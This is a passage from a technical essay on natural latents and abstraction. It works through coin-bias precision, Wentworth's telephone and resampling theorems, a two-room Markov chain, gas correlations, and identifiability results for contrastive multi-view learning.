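The draw satisfies only the stochastic definition well. The draw and the bias both have infinite deterministic error because no finite batch determines all the digits of a continuous number.

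### Choosing the precision

The other remedy is to round the share of heads. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals, and let F be the interval that contains the share. F is a function of the data, so by the sum rule its mediation error is

I(X1;X2) − H(F) + H(F|X1) + H(F|X2).

H(F) is about log2 m, so finer intervals explain more of the dependence, but they make it harder to tell from one batch which interval contains the overall share. The table gives the errors in bits for two batches of 1,000 flips.

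| Number of intervals | Mediation error | Each redundancy error | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 2,001 (the exact share) | 5.1 | 6.1 | 17.3 |

With two intervals, a single batch almost always identifies the right one, but biases on the same side of one half still vary widely. With 100 intervals, both kinds of error are larger than with 16, because the finer digits depend more on chance in these particular flips than on the coin's bias.

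The sum is smallest when the number of intervals is about half the square root of n, which makes each interval several times as wide as the remaining uncertainty. With that many intervals, the sum stays near 1.3 bits however long the batches are. Those 1.3 bits are a third of the shared information at 1,000 flips per batch and 15% at a million.

A fixed number of intervals becomes too coarse as the batches grow. Ten intervals are a reasonable choice for batches of 1,000 flips. With a million flips per batch, the redundancy error falls to 0.007 bits, but the mediation error rises to 5.6 bits because the batches now share many digits that the intervals leave out. F is then a poor mediator but an excellent redund, so any mediator must nearly determine it.

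Two agents may also choose different precisions. Suppose Alice uses 10 intervals and Bob uses 16 for the same 2,000 flips. Most of Alice's boundaries fall inside one of Bob's intervals, so his latent leaves 0.42 bits of uncertainty about hers, while the theorem guarantees at most about 1.0. Her latent leaves 1.1 bits of uncertainty about his, and the bound is 1.7. Alice and Bob have roughly the same concept of the coin's bias, but neither can translate the other's value exactly.

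## Distant parts of a gas and a slow Markov chain: from information at a distance to redundancy

Carol's two batches of flips share information because the same coin produced both. Wentworth's first account of abstraction started from distance instead. In his 2020 post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he proposed that an abstract description of a thing should contain only what still matters far away from it. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because at that range only each star's total mass and centre of mass make a difference. Someone who types 4+3 into a computer can ignore the voltages in the processor, because a few microns from the arithmetic circuit they matter only through the numbers that go in and come out.

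To make this precise, Wentworth gave each variable Xi a set of nearby variables and counted the rest as far away. A summary f(Xi) is good enough if

P(far variables | Xi) = P(far variables | f(Xi)).

We average over the other nearby variables, so they don't appear in the condition. For example, we can work out how one lump of a star's mass affects the sun by assuming typical positions for the star's other lumps.

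The post also has a stricter version for planning, in which the summary must predict the effects of interventions. For example, someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can change their route through San Francisco without changing their plans for Los Angeles, as long as the choice of highway and the arrival time stay the same.

### Temperature in distant chunks of gas

In a gas at equilibrium, collisions quickly scramble the motion of individual atoms, so the exact velocities in one region are useless for predicting those in a distant one. From measurements of one region, we can learn only the temperature and pressure of the other, which are the same throughout the gas.

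Temperature is close to a redund over chunks of gas, but not over individual atoms, because the precision of a temperature estimate depends on the number of atoms. If we estimate the temperature from the average kinetic energy of N atoms, the relative error is about √(2/(3N)). A cubic millimetre of argon at room temperature and atmospheric pressure contains about 2.5 × 10^16 atoms, so the error is about five parts in a billion, or 1.5 millionths of a degree. For a single atom, the relative error is 82%.

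If the temperature could initially be anywhere in a range of ten degrees, two such chunks share about 20 bits of information about it. The exact temperature still has a redundancy error of half a bit, as the bias of Carol's coin does, but that is a small fraction of those 20 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to two snapshots of one gas, taken at different times. An isolated gas conserves its energy, so either snapshot reveals the average energy, which gives redundancy. Chaos destroys any other information the first snapshot gives about a much later one, which gives mediation.

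### The telephone theorem

In 2021, Wentworth proved a general result about information that travels a long way and named it after the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. The message and its successive versions form a Markov chain X0 → X1 → X2 → ..., in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

The information I(X0;Xt) that the latest version gives about the original can't increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Close to the limit, each step loses almost no information, so Xt and Xt+1 support nearly the same conclusions about X0. If ft(Xt) is the probability distribution of X0 given Xt, then ft(Xt) and ft+1(Xt+1) become equal in the limit. Any information about X0 that survives a long chain is therefore carried by a quantity that each step preserves. An exact natural latent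 requires the same kind of constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2).

Suppose each player passes on a single bit and gets it wrong one time in ten. The first copy contains 0.531 bits of information about the original, but the tenth contains only 0.008. If the players also pass on the length of a message and never get that wrong, every player receives the correct length, however many players there are.

The theorem also applies to space. We can surround an object with nested shells, each separating everything inside it from everything outside, and treat the shells as the links of the chain. For example, heat from a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air, so only information about the toaster that every layer preserves can reach the thermometer.

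The quantity doesn't have to be conserved exactly at any particular step. Suppose we cut two pieces of string to match a first piece, throw the first away, and then copy each new piece twice, and so on. Every copy has an independent error of about 1 mm. No string exactly matches the one it was copied from, but the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next, because the errors of more strings cancel. However many generations we make, the average is only about 1 mm from the original length. With one copy per generation, the errors would add up without limit.

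Wentworth wrote in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) that the telephone theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half. The theorem is awkward, though, because the summary can depend on which shells we choose. One sequence might carry a quantity that another doesn't.

### What survives resampling

In 2022, Wentworth found a definition that doesn't need a choice of shells. It uses a process that starts with the values of all the variables in a system. Each step picks a variable at random, discards its value, and draws a new one from its distribution given all the others. The abstract information is the information about the initial values that remains in the final ones after many steps.

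Redrawing a variable destroys information that only that variable contains. If the other variables contain it too, the new value has to agree with them, so the information survives. In the card game with two envelopes, redrawing each suit once erases the original suits, but the colour never changes. For two observables, this procedure is the random walk that finds the blocks of a probability table, so it conserves exactly the block label. If the two observables are noisy copies of a bit, redrawing them in turn gradually erases the original bit.

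With more than two variables, the procedure selects information that is redundant in the weak sense, because each resampling step can use all the other variables together. With the three witnesses to the coin tosses, resampling one witness at a time preserves the full record, although no single witness knows all of it.

Wentworth's example of a physical abstraction is the speed of a spinning gear. We can find the speed from any small patch of the metal. If we forget how one patch was moving, we can therefore recover its rotation from the other patches, but not the vibrations of its individual atoms.

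He then argued that distant parts of a system are independent given everything that resampling conserves, whichever shells we use to define distance. By the telephone theorem, a quantity can travel far only if we can compute it from each of many separate shells. If we redraw a variable in one shell, the other shells still determine the quantity's value, so resampling conserves it.

Statisticians use the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to stop depending on the starting point quickly, and in a finite system with no zero probabilities this always happens eventually. Suppose we have a million measurements of a stick, each with an error of 1 mm. We draw a new length based on the measurements, then new measurements based on that length, and repeat. The average of the measurements moves by about 0.0014 mm in each round.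 It drifts by about 0.014 mm after a hundred rounds, and by more than the error of a single measurement after a million. Wentworth let the number of variables go to infinity so that some information would last forever.

### Only finitely many windows

This use of infinity drew the sharpest published criticism. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Nate Soares describes testing the resampling theorem, which concerns a sequence of variables. His first counterexample repeated a single variable throughout. Wentworth replied that the variables had to be distinct, so the theorem required infinitely many of them. Soares then found an infinite example in which the mutual information in the limit differed from the limit of the mutual information in finite versions of the system. He wanted to understand concepts such as "window", and there are only finitely many windows.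 He thought the problem was fatal to the theorem as it stood, but that a repair was plausible.

In the discussion under the review, Wentworth agreed that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty of extending the results to finite approximations."

The telephone theorem has a finite version, but it is weak. The information lost at one step is I(X0;Xt|Xt+1), and the losses can't add up to more than H(X0). If the message is one bit, at most 100 steps can lose 0.01 bits or more. Each loss is also a stochastic redundancy error, with X0 as the latent and Xt and Xt+1 as the observables, so the theorem implies that most pairs of neighbouring links come close to satisfying stochastic redundancy. But thousands of tiny losses can destroy the whole message, and the bound doesn't determine how much is left after a given number of steps.

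The definition of a natural latent does not use the infinite limit. We choose two observables, which can be close together or far apart, and the errors in the mediation and redundancy conditions bound how far two agents' latents can differ. Windows can be observables even if there are only ten.

### Two rooms

Wentworth and Lorell give Markov chains with two timescales as an example of a natural latent. Over a suitable number of steps, such a chain almost certainly preserves one part of its state and thoroughly scrambles the rest. Wentworth and Lorell give no numbers, but a small case is easy to calculate.

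Two rooms have eight chairs each, and a person sits in one of the sixteen, chosen at random. At each step, the person moves to a random chair in the other room with probability 0.001. Otherwise, the person flips a fair coin to decide whether to stay put or pick a random chair in the same room, possibly the same one. Let X1 be the chair at the start, X2 the chair t steps later, and Λ the room at the start.

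X1 determines Λ, so only X2 can leave any uncertainty about it. The person is in the other room at step t if the number of room changes so far is odd, which has probability

p = (1 − 0.998^t)/2.

The redundancy error is therefore h(p), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. After 20 steps, 0.998^20 is 0.961, so p is 0.0196 and the error is 0.139 bits.

Once we know the starting room, the starting chair helps to predict the final one only if the person has never changed rooms or picked a new chair, which has a chance of about 1 in 2^20, or one in a million. The resulting mediation error is about 5 × 10^−12 bits, so after 20 steps the starting room explains practically everything that the two chairs share.

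The table shows how the errors, in bits, depend on the number of steps.

| Steps | Shared information | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.000 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.000 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.99 |

After one step, the person is often still on the same chair, so the room leaves out much of what the observables share. The total error is smallest after five steps, at 0.05 bits. From then on, the room explains nearly all the dependence but gets harder to recover from the final chair. After about 124 steps, a constant has a smaller total error than the room, because so little dependence is left to explain.

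The label is a good latent only if the time between the observations is long compared with the few steps it takes to lose the information about the chair, and short compared with the thousand steps it takes on average to change rooms. The further apart these two timescales are, the better the latent. If the chance of changing rooms were one in a million per step, the redundancy error after 20 steps would be only 0.0003 bits.

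The telephone theorem does not identify this label. In the limit of infinitely many steps, the final chair gives no information about the starting room, so the only conserved quantity is a constant. The resampling definition also fails when applied to the two chairs 20 steps apart. Each redraw puts the chair in the wrong room about 2% of the time, so the label typically changes after about 50 redraws. Yet knowing the room clearly helps predict where the person will be in 20 steps.

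We can reduce the error slightly by using the room at step 10 as the latent instead of the starting room. Each observable is then only ten steps from the latent, and the two stochastic redundancy errors are 0.059 bits each, for a total of 0.118. For the room labels, this is Wyner's hidden bit, and the person's moves cause the flips on either side of it. The starting room has the advantage of being a function of the data, whereas the two chairs don't fully determine the room at step 10.

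A flask of gas that slowly leaks heat behaves in much the same way. Its average energy is a good latent between two snapshots if enough time separates them for collisions to scramble the details of the first, but not enough for much heat to escape. Critics of the earlier theorems had asked for this kind of intermediate case. Another example is the speed of a gear, which matters to someone a few feet away but leaves no trace in another galaxy.

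### What the finite definition gives up

The earlier approach was meant to take a model of a whole system and, by resampling, produce a single summary that worked for all distant regions. The natural latent conditions apply only after someone has chosen the observables, and a different choice may have a different latent or none. We had to choose the number of steps in the two-room chain, and chunks of more than a few atoms in the gas.

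This can make the definition look circular. If we obtain the concept of a dog by comparing many dogs, we must already know which things to compare. In the comments on a post by Wentworth and Lorell, one reader contrasted this with thermodynamics, which began with the observation that heat moves things and only later came to entropy and macrostates. The reader preferred this order to starting from the fact that dogs are things and working backwards, but thought it hard to avoid our own concepts altogether. The earlier definitions had a milder version of this problem, since the result of resampling depends on which variables we redraw. Wentworth's answer is that the locality of physics favours some divisions over others.

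The new definition has no counterpart to the stricter 2020 condition about interventions. Mediation and redundancy concern only probabilities, so a latent can satisfy both even if we can't use it to predict what would happen if someone changed one of the observables. A comment on *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* mentions row hammer, an attack in which a program reads one row of memory so often that electrical charges leak and flip bits in a neighbouring row. Ordinary programs hardly ever do this, so a model that ignores the charges has a tiny average error. But an attacker changes the distribution over which we took the average, so we can't use that error to judge what an attacker can do.

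Soares also criticised Wentworth's attempt to show that abstract summaries have a simple mathematical form. The attempt relied on a generalised version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which assumes that a short summary of the data preserves everything relevant to some parameter. Soares thought the results followed too easily from this strong assumption, and that the interesting question was why such summaries exist. We can use the two natural latent conditions to check whether a proposed summary works, but they also don't explain why so many things in the world have summaries that work.

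Another criticism is that information theory doesn't account for how hard a function is to compute. Suppose X2 is an encrypted copy of X1, produced by a publicly known function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Then X1 is an exact natural latent over the pair, because X2 determines it mathematically, but an agent who sees only X2 can't find it. The theorem guarantees that one agent's latent is a function of the other's, but not that anyone can compute that function.

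### Correlations left by a gas's history

Suppose a litre of argon starts with half its atoms at 280 kelvin on one side and half at 320 kelvin on the other, then settles at 300 kelvin throughout. In a further objection, one reader pointed out that because the laws of motion are deterministic, the final state must be one of the states that could have developed from the uneven start. There are far fewer of these than there are states with that temperature and pressure, so the final state isn't a random choice among all of the latter. A computer with unlimited power would therefore find that regions of the gas share more than their temperature and pressure.

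According to thermodynamics, the entropy of the gas rises by 0.0048 bits per atom as the temperatures even out, or about 10^20 bits in total. But deterministic motion of this kind can't create uncertainty about the exact state. The difference of 10^20 bits is in correlations between the atoms, which the thermodynamic calculation ignores. The two halves of the box could share nearly all of those bits, while they share only a few dozen bits about the temperature.

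The same reader suggested in reply that minds like ours can't keep track of these correlations. This fits the theory well, because P(X) is a distribution that agents assign to the observables. If neither Alice nor Bob tracks the hidden correlations, they can agree on P(X), and temperature is an approximate natural latent for both. The unlimited computer assigns different probabilities, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about how its latents relate to theirs.

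It would be a problem if slightly more capable observers kept discovering slightly richer latents, but Soares gives a reason to expect that they won't. Anyone who understands the physics can use a gas's energy to work out the range of likely velocities for one numbered particle after a long time. To do better, they would have to simulate the whole gas from almost perfect knowledge of its starting state. Between these extremes is what Soares calls a "vast barren plateau", where extra intelligence doesn't improve the prediction. He adds that quantum mechanics puts the necessary knowledge out of reach anyway.

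A rough estimate shows how wide the plateau is. An argon atom at atmospheric pressure collides nearly six billion times a second, and each collision magnifies a small error in its direction by a factor of about 200. Predicting its motion one second ahead would therefore require tens of billions of extra bits in the starting data.

Even the unlimited computer might find nothing extra in small chunks. Suppose chaos has scattered the possible states as evenly as a random selection would. The hidden correlations then involve almost all the atoms at once, and they can be detected from two regions only if the regions together make up nearly the whole gas. At room temperature, an argon atom has an entropy of about 27 bits, thousands of times the 0.0048 bits per atom in the correlations, so leaving out one atom in 5,000 would be enough to hide them. Similarly, the share of heads in Carol's flips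 made two batches strongly dependent when together they were the whole sequence, but hardly affected ten flips out of 1,000. Temperature and pressure would then remain a good mediator between two cubic-millimetre chunks of a litre of argon for every observer, but not between the two halves of the box.

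## Two photographs of one object: recovering shared content by learning

With the gas, physicists already knew to look for temperature. Suppose instead that a computer is given thousands of pairs of photographs, each pair showing one object in different lighting and from different angles, and has to learn what the two photographs in a pair share. Under certain assumptions, a standard method of training neural networks provably finds this shared content. The result is the largest redund over the two photographs, but it isn't always a mediator.

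### Learning from pairs

Multi-view learning means learning from several observations of one thing. The views may come from different instruments, such as a camera and a microphone, or a program may make them by cropping, rotating or recolouring one photograph. Such edits, known as data augmentation, are common in self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without human labels.

The network, or encoder, turns each photograph into a short list of numbers, its representation. If the only goal were to give both photographs in a pair the same representation, the encoder could give every photograph the same numbers. Contrastive training prevents this by also using photographs from other pairs. The encoder has to make each photograph's representation more similar to its partner's than to the others'. The usual loss function, InfoNCE, averages

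−log [exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i,j)/τ)],

where s(i,j) is the similarity between the representations of photograph i and the partner of photograph j, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all j. With very many photographs, and similarity measured by squared distance, minimising this loss amounts to minimising the average squared difference within pairs minus the entropy of the representation. The first term aligns the two views and the second spreads the representations out.

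Hidden variables are identifiable if the data determine them up to a stated ambiguity. One photograph of each object isn't enough to identify them. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that if an unknown nonlinear function mixes several hidden variables, independent observations of its output can't determine those variables, even when they are independent of one another. A second photograph of each object adds the missing information.

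### The theorem and its proof

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the hidden variables into content c and style s. A smooth, invertible function f renders them as a photograph, x = f(c,s). The second photograph, x̃ = f(c,s̃), has the same content, but some randomly chosen style variables have changed. Each style variable must have a positive probability of changing, and every sufficiently small change must be possible. Style may depend on content. Because f is invertible, a photograph determines all of its hidden variables, so nothing relevant can be out of sight.

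Suppose the encoder g is smooth and outputs as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content variables. If g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

then g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. Here H is the entropy of a continuous variable, which can be negative. For numbers between 0 and 1 it is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when they are uniform. The theorem recovers the content as a block, so h may mix the individual content variables together.

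For example, suppose the content is an object's size and the style is the photograph's brightness. The two are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each photograph has a new brightness. Here are the losses for four encoders, with entropy in nats.

| Encoder output | Mean squared difference | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |
| Brightness | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Average of size and brightness | 0.042 | −0.193 | 0.235 |
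| Size | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof first shows that some function of the content always reaches a loss of zero. This function replaces the first content variable with its percentile, the second with its percentile among objects that have the same first value, and so on. The resulting numbers are uniform and the same for both photographs. Every encoder that minimizes the loss must therefore also have uniform outputs that always match within a pair.

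Next, suppose such an encoder's output depended on brightness at some point. Because the encoder is smooth, the same would be true throughout a small region around that point. With positive probability, the brightness changes within this region from one photograph to the other, so the outputs would sometimes differ. This contradicts the first step, so the output depends only on content. Finally, h is smooth and turns a positive density into a uniform one, and Roland Zimmermann and colleagues showed that such a function is invertible.

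The second step is a continuous version of the random walk that finds the blocks of a probability table. If we keep changing a photograph's style, we can reach every photograph with the same content and none with different content. The content is therefore the block label, and every smooth redund is a function of it.

In theory, any positive chance of a style change is enough. But if the brightness changed in only 1% of pairs, an encoder that recorded brightness would have a loss of just 0.0017. With a finite set of photographs, that loss might be indistinguishable from the best encoder's during training.

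### Tests on rendered objects

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables, using a random neural network as the rendering function. They trained an encoder, predicted the hidden variables from its output, and scored the predictions by R², the share of a variable's variance that the prediction explains. Content scored at least 0.98 in all four versions of the test. Style scored 0.07 when all the variables were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content. The 0.80 is compatible with the theorem, because when style depends on content, much of it can be predicted from content alone. For the same reason, R² can't show whether the encoder has discarded a style variable that depends on content.

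The encoder also needs the right number of outputs. With too few, it records only a mixture of the content variables, and with too many, it fills the spare ones with style. In the size-and-brightness example, this happens because a constant spare output makes the loss infinite, while one that records brightness adds only 0.167.

von Kügelgen and colleagues then rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a cow, with ten further variables for position, rotation, colour and lighting. They compared changing the variables before rendering with editing the finished images. In the table, the scores for shape are shares of correct guesses and the others are R².

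| How the views differ | Shape | Spotlight position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hues before rendering | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Colour distortion of the image | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Small crops of the image | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the encoder learned the background hue perfectly but did no better than chance on shape, even though both crops come from the same object. Colour distortion removed hue as a shortcut. The theorem doesn't predict the failure on shape. One likely reason is that the edits produce images that no setting of the eleven variables could render, which breaks the theorem's assumptions.

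The choice of edits also determines what counts as content. If Alice trains an encoder on recoloured images and Bob trains one on crops, their data have different redunds, even if both start from the same photographs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge caution in medical imaging, where a feature that varies between edited views might matter for a diagnosis.

### Canonical correlations

The search for what two sets of measurements share is much older than neural networks. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, trace it to Harold Hotelling, who introduced canonical correlation analysis in 1936. His method takes a weighted sum of each set, with the weights chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. One of his examples used schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores.

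If the highest canonical correlation is exactly 1, the two sums are the same variable up to scale, so the data have an exact redund. The data can also have an exact redund when the highest correlation is below 1, because the method considers only weighted sums. In the original envelope game, with the suits numbered 1 to 4 and the red ones first, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8. Colour can be computed from either number, and the two results have a correlation of 1, but colour isn't a multiple of either number. For Gaussian data, weighted sums are enough, and Wyner's common information is the sum of ½ log2((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) over all the canonical correlations ρ.

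Later versions searched among nonlinear functions, using kernel methods from 2000 and neural networks from 2013. Nonlinear functions can capture variables like colour, but Karakasis and Saad point out that a sufficiently flexible pair of functions can also produce agreement between views that share nothing.

Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, give conditions under which high correlation does reveal a shared variable. In their model, each of two views is an invertible function of a shared part and its own private part. The two functions may differ, and the shared part and both private parts are independent. They prove that maximising the correlation between the outputs of two invertible encoders recovers the shared part up to an invertible map. If each encoder must also keep its shared and private outputs independent,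 it recovers the private part too. In a test on images of cars, they combined the shared output for a red convertible with private outputs from other cars, and a decoder produced images of the red convertible from the other cars' angles. Without the independence requirement, the private output could also contain the type of car.

Many users of these methods want the shared part because they expect it to be enough for some later task. Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues call this assumption multi-view redundancy in *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026). It concerns an outside target, as with the two sensors, and can fail even when the encoder recovers the shared content perfectly. For example, the shared content of two photographs taken in different light may be enough to name the object, but not to estimate the time of day.

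### Captions and overlapping views

A photograph and its caption come from different rendering functions. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to two different functions and adds variables that affect only one view, such as the background of the image or the phrasing of the caption. With a separate encoder for each view, the same combination of alignment and entropy recovers the content up to an invertible map. In experiments on artificial data, R² was at least 0.95 for content and zero for the variables specific to one view.

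Daunhawer and colleagues also tested rendered images with captions, in which the content was the object's shape and position. The encoders recovered both, except when given fewer than three or four outputs, and mostly discarded the object's rotation and the lighting. But which of five phrasings the caption used could be predicted from the text encoder's output with 48–80% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The theorem assumes continuous variables, and they attribute this failure to phrasing being discrete.

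With more than two views, some variables may be common to only some of them. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, give the example of a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, each of which reveals part of the patient's condition. Their main mathematical example has six hidden variables and four views:

| View | Hidden variables |
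|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

All four views share variables 1 and 2, and the theorem guarantees that we can recover these as a block. To recover what each smaller group shares as well, we could train new encoders for each of the 11 groups of two or more views. But Yao and colleagues prove that one encoder per view is enough if the training also learns which outputs to compare within each group.

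We can then combine the results from different pairs of views. Views 1 and 2 share variables 1, 2, 3 and 5, while views 1 and 3 share 1, 2, 3 and 4, so we can isolate variables 1, 2 and 3 as a block. We can also isolate variable 5, but only if it is independent of that block. On two sets of images, the method scored 0.42 and 0.30 out of 1 for separating individual variables. An older method, which had to reconstruct the images, scored 0.11 and 0.09.

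### Results from 2025 and 2026

The earlier theorems recover the shared content only up to an arbitrary invertible map, which can bend and stretch the content and make it hard to read. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) shows that nonlinear canonical correlation analysis can recover hidden variables up to an affine map, which allows only linear mixing and a shift. This result requires stronger assumptions about how the hidden variables are distributed.

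Other papers examine the theorems' assumptions. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that recovery also depends on how the pairs are sampled and which solutions the network tends to learn. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out that the theorems assume the network can represent the required relationship.

*DISCERN* (2026), which concerns medical data, gives a short example of what is lost by keeping only the content common to all views. Three views contain one variable, but only two of them also contain a second. The second variable could be evidence of a disease that two tests detect, but nobody can recover it from what all three tests share. The proposed remedy is to train the encoders to reconstruct the rest of each view as well.

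Vo and colleagues, in November 2026, likewise learn a shared and a private representation for each view. Earlier methods compare every pair of views, which takes 45 comparisons for ten views. The new method compares each view's shared representation with the average of them all, which takes only ten. For very large samples, the loss becomes the mean squared distance from the average minus λ times the average's entropy, where λ is an adjustable weight. They prove that minimising this loss recovers what all the views share, up to an invertible map, for any number of views. The proof makes the usual assumptions that rendering is invertible, the content is shared exactly, and the number of outputs is right.

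The method first reconstructs each view as well as possible from the shared average, then trains the private representation to correct the result. This makes the private representation more likely to record only what the average leaves out.

Vo and colleagues tested the method on grey images of objects with captions that named each object's shape, texture and colour. Shape and texture were therefore shared, and colour was private to the text. With more than eight numbers per representation, shape and texture could be predicted from the shared part with nearly 100% accuracy, and colour could always be predicted from the private text part. But the separation was incomplete. With 64 numbers, texture could be predicted from the private text part with up to 46% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. For every competing method, this figure was over 90%.

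Real recordings were harder to separate. In a set of videos with 309 kinds of labels, people had marked each label as audible, visible or both. One clip had the sound label "wind noise" and the picture label "wind rustling leaves", but anyone who sees the leaves moving can guess the sound. For every method, private representations that better predicted private labels also contained more shared information.

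In the last test, each method had to pick the caption that matched an image. On the ordinary test set, the new method was right for 50.7% of images, compared with 58.6% for a retrained version of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images and text. The researchers then added copies of the captions with one word changed. The new method chose an altered caption for 7–11% of images, compared with 23–30% for CLIP. But it chose wrong unaltered captions more often, so the two methods found the right caption about equally often (46–48% of the time for the new method and 44–47% for CLIP).

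### When the content is a natural latent

In all these theorems, the recovered content is exactly the same in every view and each view determines it, so it satisfies redundancy exactly. Given one view, the content is therefore independent of the other, though von Kügelgen and colleagues mistakenly write that this does not hold in their setting. They are right that the two views need not be independent given the content, which is what the mediation condition requires.

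Lyu and colleagues' model satisfies the mediation condition because, once we know the shared part, only the private parts can vary, and they are independent of each other. The shared part is therefore an exact natural latent, and so is any invertible function of it that an encoder learns. If Alice and Bob train separate encoders on such data and both reach the optimum, each can translate the other's representation into their own.

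In von Kügelgen and colleagues' model, mediation fails if some of the style carries over from one photograph to the other. In their artificial data, the second style is the first plus random noise. If the noise has the same variance as the style and all variables are independent, the two values of each style variable have a correlation of 0.71 and share half a bit of information. With five style variables, the mediation error is 2.5 bits.

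The error can be much larger when some style variables don't change at all. Suppose brightness has 256 equally likely levels, and the second photograph keeps the first photograph's level with probability 1/4 and otherwise gets a new level at random. Given the content, the two levels share 1.2 bits of information. Each doubling of the number of levels adds about a quarter of a bit, so the error is infinite for a continuous variable. Since the largest redund doesn't mediate, the photographs have no exact natural latent.

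In practice, people often edit both photographs, which von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend because it increases the variation within a pair. Editing both also improves mediation. If each photograph independently has a 3/4 chance of getting a new brightness, both keep the original only one time in 16, and the shared information falls from 1.2 to 0.18 bits.

Style can depend on content without breaking mediation. Suppose people photograph cows mostly by day and hares mostly at dusk, and take the two photographs of each animal on unrelated occasions. Once we know the animal is a cow, the light in one photograph doesn't help predict the light in the other.

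In Daunhawer and colleagues' model, the variables specific to one view are independent, so they don't violate the mediation condition, but the style variables can. The paper's captions name the object's colour only roughly, so colour counts as style. Two objects with the same shape and position can differ in colour, so the image helps to predict the colour word even when shape and position are known.

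The content common to all four of Yao and colleagues' views doesn't mediate, because views 1 and 2 also share variables 3 and 5. All six variables together do mediate, and any two views determine all six, so the six variables form a natural latent in the weak sense. Vo and colleagues' method has the same problem with three or more views, because information that only some views share ends up in the private representations.

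Even if the content doesn't mediate between the photographs, it is still a redund, so Bob can use any latent that explains all the dependence between them to compute what Alice's encoder learned. Alice may not be able to compute Bob's latent, because it could also include the brightness that carried over.

### Noise in the views

The theorems require exactly shared content. Suppose each photograph gives only a noisy reading of the object's size, and the two readings are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. Their exact common part is a constant, however small the noise, so no encoder can reach zero loss.

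Training can still find something useful. If the encoder converts each reading to its percentile, the outputs are uniform and typically differ by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the loss is 0.018, far below the 0.167 for an unrelated brightness. But if brightness carried over between photographs with a correlation of 0.9, recording it would give the same loss as recording size, and there would be no way to tell from the data which was content and which was style. Daunhawer and colleagues acknowledge that measurement errors and hidden parts of a scene make this distinction less clear, and they leave the case of noisily shared variables open. In their experiments, encoders with spare outputs recorded some of these variables too.

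Vo and colleagues describe a related obstacle using Ian Fischer's criterion of minimum necessary information. A representation meets the criterion if it is computed from one view and has exactly I(X1;X2) bits of information about each view. All three errors of a stochastic natural latent are then zero, so the criterion can be met only when the views have an exact natural latent. For other pairs, a method must lose some shared information or keep some private information, as happened with the videos. Any latent that explains all the dependence between the two Gaussian readings has two redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.93 bits.

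Lyu and colleagues' approximate theorem covers a different source of error. It assumes the content is exactly shared and bounds how badly an encoder trained on N pairs fails to separate it from the private parts, measured by the average squared sensitivity of the shared output to small changes in the private variables. For suitable networks, the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many pairs. If the network can't represent the right function, a further term remains however many pairs there are. A more flexible network reduces this term but needs more data.

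Wentworth and Lorell's approximate theorem allows noisy content, but it doesn't provide a training method. One could train an encoder on noisy pairs, round its output to keep the deterministic errors finite, and then estimate the errors. If they were small, the theorem would limit how far the rounded output could differ from another agent's latent, even though the identifiability theorems would no longer apply.

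## Three bits with a parity rule: how the division into observables decides the latent

The natural latent can depend on how the data are divided into observables. Two photographs of an object are already separate images, but other data can be divided in more than one way. Suppose A and B are the results of two fair coin tosses, written as 0 and 1, and C = A xor B, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The possible values of (A,B,C) are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4. Any two of the bits are independent, and any two determine the third.

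Alice takes the pair (A,B) as her first observable and C as her second. Her natural latent is C. She can compute it from the pair or read it from the second observable, so redundancy holds. Given C, the second observable is fixed, so mediation holds too.

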